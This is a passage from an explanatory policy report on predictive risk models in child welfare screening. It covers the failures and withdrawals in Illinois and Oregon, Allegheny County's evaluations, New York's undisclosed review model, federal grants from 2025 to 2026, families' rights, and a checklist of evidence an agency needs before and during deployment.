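The missed deaths are weaker evidence against the Illinois model than they seem, because any model of such a rare event will miss many cases. In its developers' tests, the Los Angeles model would have missed nine of 19 homicide victims. To judge the Illinois model, one would need to know how many severely harmed children it flagged. Walker said it had predicted none of "the bad cases", and Eckerd did not give a count in its reply.

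The records were also poor. The *Tribune* found many data entry errors in two of the fatal cases. The program also often failed to link a child's investigation to those of siblings or of other adults in the home. Eckerd says the department acknowledged supplying faulty data. Nobody can now tell how much of the failure came from the model and how much from its data. Either way, the state was right to stop showing staff those scores.

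### Oregon's fairness correction and withdrawal

Oregon's Safety at Screening tool gave every child on a report two scores from 1 to 4, one for removal and one for a future investigation. Unlike the AFST, it used only the child welfare agency's own data. Its designers added a "fairness correction", which Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief* describes as reducing racial and ethnic disproportionality in "misidentified risk". This probably means making error rates more alike across groups.

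Suppose two groups each include 1,000 children who will not be removed from their homes. A single cutoff flags 300 of them in group A and 150 in group B. Raising group A's cutoff until it also flags 150 would make these errors equal, but some group A children who will be removed would then fall below the cutoff. A correction like this gives up equal calibration to get equal rates of false alarms.

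The brief says that the correction improved the predictions for each racial group, but it gives no error rates from before or after. It lists results the department expected by December 2019, including fewer investigations of low-scoring reports and less disproportionate placement of children of colour. These would have been hard to attribute to the tool, because the state was merging its district hotlines into one at the same time and hired about 70% of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare. The department admitted that isolating the effect of any one change might be difficult.

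On May 19, 2022, the department told staff by email that hotline workers would stop using the tool at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022) report in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that the email cited "extensive analysis" and the aim of reducing disparities in who is investigated. Weeks earlier, the same reporters had published an investigation of the AFST, which had inspired Oregon's tool. A spokesman said the state was moving to Structured Decision Making, the points-based form, and that the algorithm could not be used with the new process. He would not describe the disparities or give further reasons.

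Other agencies can therefore learn very little from Oregon's experience. Oregon may have switched because the correction failed, because screeners ignored the scores, or because the state preferred a method that many others use. The switch also does not show that the form treats families more equally. The form's official manual, Oregon Department of Human Services' *SDM® Screening and Response Time Assessment* (2024), does not compare the two methods.

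California's state government also decided against a hotline model, after a three-year pilot that began in 2016. A state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). This appears to be the same project in which the model identified high-risk children much better than the state's Structured Decision Making form. If so, the decision left California with the less accurate tool, but it is still defensible because predicting placements better does not guarantee that anyone will be safer.

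### Why Allegheny County kept its tool

Allegheny County has also had bad news about its model, including an inflated accuracy estimate, a software fault that hid most high-risk flags, and an outside audit that found wide racial gaps in the scores. It responded by changing the tool or defending it.

Allegheny County was in a better position to decide whether to keep its model because it had planned for evaluation early. Its Department of Human Services dates the formal evaluation to 2015, the year before the launch. That year it sought one outside firm to study how staff used the tool and another team to measure its effects. It later published both evaluations, the ethical review, long reports on V1 and V2, and its rebuttals of critics such as Virginia Eubanks. It also gave researchers the data in which they found several of the tool's faults.

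More problems are known with Allegheny County's tool than with Oregon's partly because the county has been more open, so the difference does not mean that Oregon's tool was better. Even Allegheny County has published far less about V3. The case for keeping the county's tool rests on evidence that it has not widened racial gaps compared with earlier practice, and on signs that staff now investigate more high-scoring and fewer low-scoring children. The county has no trial of its own showing that children are safer.

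### New York City's undisclosed reviews

Since 2018, New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used its best-known model after the hotline stage, to choose which cases get an extra "quality assurance" review. The agency opens tens of thousands of investigations a year and can give only 200 or 300 cases a month this review. The model uses 279 variables, and the agency trained it on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child came to severe harm.

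A senior specialist may then meet the investigators on a selected case and tell them to do more, such as interview relatives, consult the agency's lawyers or refer the family to services. The model's variables include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the caretaker's mental health, and the number and length of calls about a child. Race is not an input, but the agency accepts in its internal audit that geography may partly act as a proxy for it.

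The audit also warns that the model's predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", because severe harm is rare. The model may still be useful. Suppose that 50 in every 10,000 investigated children will be severely harmed, and that 20 of them are among the 500 with the highest scores. Then 96% of those 500 children will not be severely harmed, but the rate of severe harm among them is eight times the average. Reviewing their cases first could be sensible, but treating each of their families as dangerous would be a serious mistake. The audit found that the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's old criteria, such as a child under one year old or a caretaker who misused drugs.

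The model became controversial in 2025 because so few people knew about it. The Markup obtained the audit through a public records request and found that ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. Several lawyers and advocates who work with the agency every day first heard of the model from the reporters. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, said the evidence her office receives contains no sign that such tools exist.

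ACS had disclosed the model, but only in brief entries in the yearly list of automated tools that city agencies must publish. The dispute has continued because the entries still give little detail. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a strongly critical article from August, counts six algorithms at the agency and objects that the yearly reports do not explain in detail what data trained them or how caseworkers use them. The agency maintains that public oversight is unnecessary because the algorithms only set priorities for staff to review.

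This is a weak defence because, although staff make the decisions, the model determines which families get a second review by more senior staff, and that review can lead to calls to teachers and relatives. A better argument for keeping the flag from caseworkers is the one Allegheny County gives for hiding the score from investigators, which is that they might find what the score led them to expect. But that is not a reason to keep the flag from a parent's lawyer, or to leave the public to learn the list of variables from a journalist.

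ACS has not studied whether the extra review changes what happens to families, and a spokesperson said that designing an experiment to test this was not feasible. That is hard to accept, because researchers in Northampton County ran a randomised trial of a very similar use, giving scores to supervisors of investigations. New York could also compare families just above the cutoff with those just below it, which requires no experiment.

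### The federal push since November 2025

The federal government now promotes predictive analytics in child welfare. On November 13, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14359, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs the health secretary to expand states' use of predictive analytics and AI for recruiting and keeping caregivers, matching them with children, and sending federal money to where it works best. The order does not mention scoring families or screening hotline calls.

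The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) went further in its issue brief of March 5, 2026, which followed a discussion with outside experts and officials in December 2025. ACF lists hotline screening as the first use, and also includes supervising investigations and monitoring families whose children remain at home. It cites randomised and other studies as signs that the tools could improve safety and reduce disparities. ACF calls this "potential", which is an appropriate word for results like those from Larimer County.

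The Administration for Children and Families' May press release, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), dates both the discussion and the brief a year too early. It also says the order directs ACF to expand predictive analytics "to improve outcomes for children and families", which makes the order sound much broader than it is.

In August 2026 ACF awarded the $6 million to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets about $600,000 for a three-year pilot starting on September 30, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or paperwork. Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children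 Using Algorithm* (2026) reports that Indiana's pilot will match foster children with families. In 2017 Eckerd listed Indiana, Ohio and Oklahoma as users of variants of the model that Illinois had just dropped, so at least three of the ten have some experience to draw on.

#### What the grant notice requires

The rules for applicants in the Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) are most specific about monitoring. An agency must explain how it will recalibrate the model by re-examining the weights, how it will set and check its risk thresholds, and when staff can override them. It must also have a plan to measure the project's performance and must share its findings with other agencies.

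Under the notice, evaluation is worth 10 of the 120 available points, the same as the bonus for joining ACF's foster home initiative, while organisational capacity is worth 40. Reviewers also consider testing and validation under the 25 points for the overall approach. The evaluation criteria mostly concern project management, such as tracking activities and outcomes. The notice does not require an outside evaluator or a comparison group, so an agency could meet its terms without finding out whether the model made a difference.

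Under the notice, agencies should involve families and community groups in designing and overseeing the model. The notice does not require agencies to publish the model's variables or accuracy, or to tell families that a model has scored them.

Applicants must show experience with "ethical and equity considerations", including reducing bias, but they do not have to report error rates by race or disability. The notice also bars them, as far as the law allows, from spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including research. Checking whether a model makes more mistakes about Black families is ordinary quality control, and ACF may well see it that way, but a cautious state official could still skip the check for fear of breaking the rule.

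The legislative website of North Carolina, one of the grantees, carries a document called *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*. It recommends, but does not require, some of the missing checks: independent evaluation, tests across demographic groups and validation against serious injuries and deaths. States can also avoid the grant's conditions, because ACF will reimburse half of certain costs for any state that invests in predictive modelling.

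### The Justice Department's inquiry and families' rights

The strongest outside check on the AFST might have come from the US Justice Department. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the department's civil rights lawyers were examining the tool for possible discrimination against families with disabilities. Several people had filed formal complaints the previous autumn, and according to two sources cited in WESA (2023), the department's lawyers had urged them to file.

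No outcome of the inquiry appears to be public. Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*, which covered the new grants in June 2026, described the inquiry only as something reported in 2023. Without a published outcome, readers cannot tell whether the complaints about the tool were justified. It is still unsettled whether an agency may legally raise a family's score because of a parent's recorded diagnosis, and ten more jurisdictions are now beginning pilots.

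Families have few rights to challenge a score. A parent facing the removal of a child can have a lawyer and contest the evidence in court, but in Pittsburgh the court does not see the score, and in New York the parent's lawyer does not know whether there was one. By the time a case reaches court, the visit that a score helped bring about has already happened. Nothing in the order, the brief or the grant notice gives families the right to be notified, to correct their records or to appeal.

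Jasmine Mitchell, a student in Brooklyn, went through two ACS investigations in 2021 and 2022. The agency deemed both unfounded, and she blames the calls on an ex-boyfriend and a former business partner. "I'm still in the database," she told The Markup. She cannot find out whether those calls would raise her score if someone reported her again.

The Digital Fairness Act, a New York State bill that the New York Civil Liberties Union supports, would require an agency to tell people when it has used an automated tool on them and to let them contest the decision. It would also require a civil rights audit before an agency deploys a tool.

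An agency can't consult a parent before deciding whether to check on a child that night, but it could send a notice after the investigation closes, listing the records that the model used. Parents could then point out mistakes, which would stop the same errors from prompting another visit.

### Evidence to have before launch and during use

An agency considering a model can learn most from failures elsewhere. Each check in the table would have prevented or revealed one of them.

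| Before launch, the agency should have | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A public explanation of what staff will do about a high score | New Zealand's minister concluded that officials would watch children come to harm |
| A comparison of the displayed risk with actual outcomes | Illinois told staff that 4,100 children had a 90% chance of death or injury |
| A silent run on live calls, with every input checked against the original records | Allegheny's first software entered false zeros and hid most high-risk flags |
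| A test on families whom the model has never seen | Siblings on both sides of the split inflated V1's accuracy |
| Published error rates by group, before and after any correction | Nobody outside Oregon's agency can tell whether its fairness correction worked |
| An estimate of how many flags staff can handle | Alerts overwhelmed caseworkers in Illinois |
| A comparison group, and no other major changes at the same time | Oregon rebuilt its hotline during the rollout, and Allegheny changed its field screen rule |

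The silent run takes the least effort of these and is probably the most neglected. The software scores real calls for a few months, but nobody sees the scores, so a fault harms no one. The comparison group takes the most effort, but training staff in stages makes it easier. Oregon trained its screeners in batches of 20 to 30. If it had chosen the training order by lottery, it could have compared trained and untrained screeners handling the same kinds of calls in the same months.

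Once the tool is in use, the agency should recalculate a sample of scores every month and recheck the predicted rates whenever a form, code or rule changes. Benefits data drifted so far in Allegheny County that the developers had to drop 16 features. When supervisors give reasons for overriding a score, someone who can change the model should reply, because staff in Pittsburgh stopped giving feedback when they got no useful answer. The agency should also use hospital records, or another source it does not write itself, to check whether children are safer. New York has used its model since 2018 without measuring this.

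The agency should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the model. It should remove scores it knows to be wrong from the screen the same day, along with any default that depends on them. A tool that has had a fair trial and changed nothing for children is not worth the intrusion or the cost. If the agency withdraws a model, it should publish the analysis, which Oregon did not do, and test the replacement by the same standards. Screeners will still have to decide which families to visit. A paper form or unaided judgement can also miss children in danger and treat families unequally, and they leave fewer records to check.
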